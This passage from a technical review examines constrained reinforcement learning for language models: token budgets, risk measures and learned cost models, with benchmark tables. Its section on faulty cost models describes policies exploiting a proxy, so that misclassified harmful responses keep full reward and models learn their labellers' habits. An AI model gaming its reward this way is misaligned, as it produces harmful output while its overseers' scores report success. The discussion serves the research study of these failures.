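The team then trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and giving an integer. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

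| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

GDPO also standardises each part separately but has no multipliers. At 7 billion parameters, its answers were half as long as the new method's, and it got many more problems wrong. Its weights may simply have favoured brevity, since the comparison doesn't show how its accuracy and answer length change with different weights. PPO with a multiplier was slightly more accurate than the new method at that size, but it requires training a critic.

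The driving results allow a closer comparison with reward engineering. A 3-billion-parameter model planned routes from camera images in recorded traffic scenes, with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Constrained training raised its overall score on the real test scenes from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.774. Four versions with fixed weights all scored lower than the starting model, and the best of them, with weights based on that model's weaknesses, reached 0.623. However, the team tried only two sets of weights, and the constrained model missed all three of its limits on these scenes. Against a target of 99% for each, it stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, avoided collisions 95.7% of the time and drove in the right direction 98.9% of the time. On harder synthetic scenes, PPO with a multiplier scored higher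 than the new method, at 0.536 compared with 0.516.

Another group has since used the method on clinical agents in *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026). They first filter out actions that the environment does not allow, then train with a multiplier and separately standardised costs.

### Token budgets

Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write far more than they need to. A common remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for length from the reward. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) advises keeping this penalty small so that it doesn't disturb the main reward too much. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several variations, including one that states the desired length in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it.

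A token budget is an easy constraint to state, because a program can count tokens exactly. *Leash* (2025) begins with a limit on every answer but replaces it with a limit on the average, which is easier to enforce. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, also limit the average, so that hard problems can take more tokens than easy ones. For a budget of B tokens, an answer of length L has the cost

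max(0, (L − B)/B).

With a token budget B = 2,000 and a penalty weight λ = 0.4, a correct answer scores 1 if it stays within the budget and 0.8 if it uses 3,000 tokens. The usual update adjusts λ to keep the average answer length in each batch near B.

Without the maximum with zero, every token saved earns a bonus, and in the team's test the answers collapsed early in training to extremely short, useless text. The cancellation that Girgis and colleagues identified may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues combine reward and cost before standardising. In a group of wrong answers, the shortest would get the highest advantage however small λ was.

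They also cap λ at B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the length of the longest possible answer. The cap is 1 when the budget is 2,000 tokens and the longest possible answer is 4,000. This prevents a correct answer from scoring below a wrong one that stays within the budget. The table shows results for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

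| Training | Correct on first attempt | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| L1-Max (length target in the prompt) | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune (shortening in stages) | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

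Changing the budget required no other retuning, as should be the case with a constraint. But at every budget, the trained model exceeded its limit on the test problems. The limit applied to the training problems, where answers were cut off at 4,000 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 32,000. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 3,976 on average. The comparison includes only one fixed penalty per starting model, and the lead over ThinkPrune is only 0.6 percentage points, with no error bars.

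Liu and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to the multiplier's step size, which they varied from 0.001 to 0.01. However, they lowered the cap for the largest step size, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of step size. The other runs used a cap of 0.3, half of what the formula gives for that budget. The designer therefore still chooses a step size and a cap along with the budget.

The theoretical guarantee is weak too. Changing the cost from linear to clipped loses at most B/L_max of the reward, but with a budget B of 2,000 and a maximum L_max of 4,000, that bound would allow accuracy to fall by 50 percentage points.

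### Risk measures

A KL penalty already contains a risk measure. The highest penalised score that training can reach on a prompt is

w log E[exp(r/w)],

where the average is over the starting model's responses. This is the entropic risk measure with β = −1/w, and a negative β means seeking risk. Suppose one starting model earns 1 point in 10% of its responses and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.4. At w = 0.25 the first has a value of 0.46 and the second 0.4. The erratic model is the better starting point, because training can make its rare good responses common.

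The same measure can focus a reasoning model's training on hard problems. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the chance of success determines the whole distribution of rewards on a problem, so a higher chance never scores worse under CVaR or the entropic measure. But applying the entropic measure to each problem and averaging the results changes how much each problem counts. At β = −2, an extra percentage point of success on a problem that the model never solves counts 7.4 times as much as on one that it nearly always solves. At β = 2 the ratio is reversed. The extra weight has no effect in GRPO until the model solves the problem at least once, because the advantages are all zero when every reward in a group is the same.

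A designer worried about rare toxic outputs needs the opposite attitude to risk, and could maximise the CVaR of a safety score. However, few responses would then be available to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 responses for their summarising tasks, which leaves only five per batch at α = 0.01. If one response in 1,000 is severely toxic, 60% of these batches contain none. Searching for prompts that provoke harm, as Dai and colleagues did, makes such responses more frequent, but the training prompts then no longer match ordinary use.

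Risk aversion also makes errors in the human feedback more damaging. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, from September 2026, studies an agent that receives one comparison per episode, while an adversary can reverse up to C of the K answers. The total loss compared with the best policy is at most about

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ measures how strongly comparisons respond to differences in reward. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second, which comes from the false answers, by 20. CVaR can give a bad episode up to 1/α times its normal weight, so an error about that episode grows by the same factor.

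The paper's remedy is to give less weight to comparisons the agent knows little about, and to fix each weight before seeing the answer. This consistently reduced losses under four kinds of attack. The theory assumes the reward is linear in known features, which is very different from a language model's reward.

### When the cost model is wrong

A learned cost model is also a proxy, so a policy can exploit its mistakes. The cost models that Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds misclassified about 15% of test responses. Suppose such a model misclassifies 14% of harmful responses and 14% of harmless ones, and 53% of all responses are harmful, as with Alpaca. If training removed every response that the cost model flags, 15.5% of the remaining responses would still be harmful. Training could then make these more common, because a harmful response that the cost model classifies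 as harmless keeps its full helpfulness score.

The final figure of 2.45% is evidence that this did not happen on a large scale, because people, not the cost model, judged those responses. But those people were the project's own crowdworkers. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because the model may have learned their habits. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

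Keeping the policy close to its starting point helps, because the scoring models are most reliable on text like their training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimisation of an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality once the KL divergence is large enough. A cost limit therefore depends on a KL penalty to keep the policy close, or on fresh data to retrain the cost model. Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model every round and report substantial financial costs. Some recent work, such as *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), removes the KL penalty. That is less dangerous when a program checks the answers and counts the tokens, because there is no learned score to exploit.

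A limit on the average has a further weakness when the cost can be negative, because the model can offset a dangerous response with very harmless ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one dangerous response with a cost of 30 average −1.5, which meets a limit of zero. An indicator cost prevents this offsetting, but it gives a rude remark the same cost as instructions for a weapon. A CVaR limit at α = 0.1 would catch the dangerous response in this example, although it could miss one in 10,000.

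*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other alternatives to constraining the average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee of safety, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both rely on the cost model's scores, so neither can detect harms that the model does not score as harmful.

It is unclear how far developers use such constraints in the models they deploy. Dai, Girgis, Liu and their colleagues all trained research models with at most 7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining several scoring models with weights adjusted by hand. Girgis and colleagues say that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, also typically combines its objectives into a single reward in practice.
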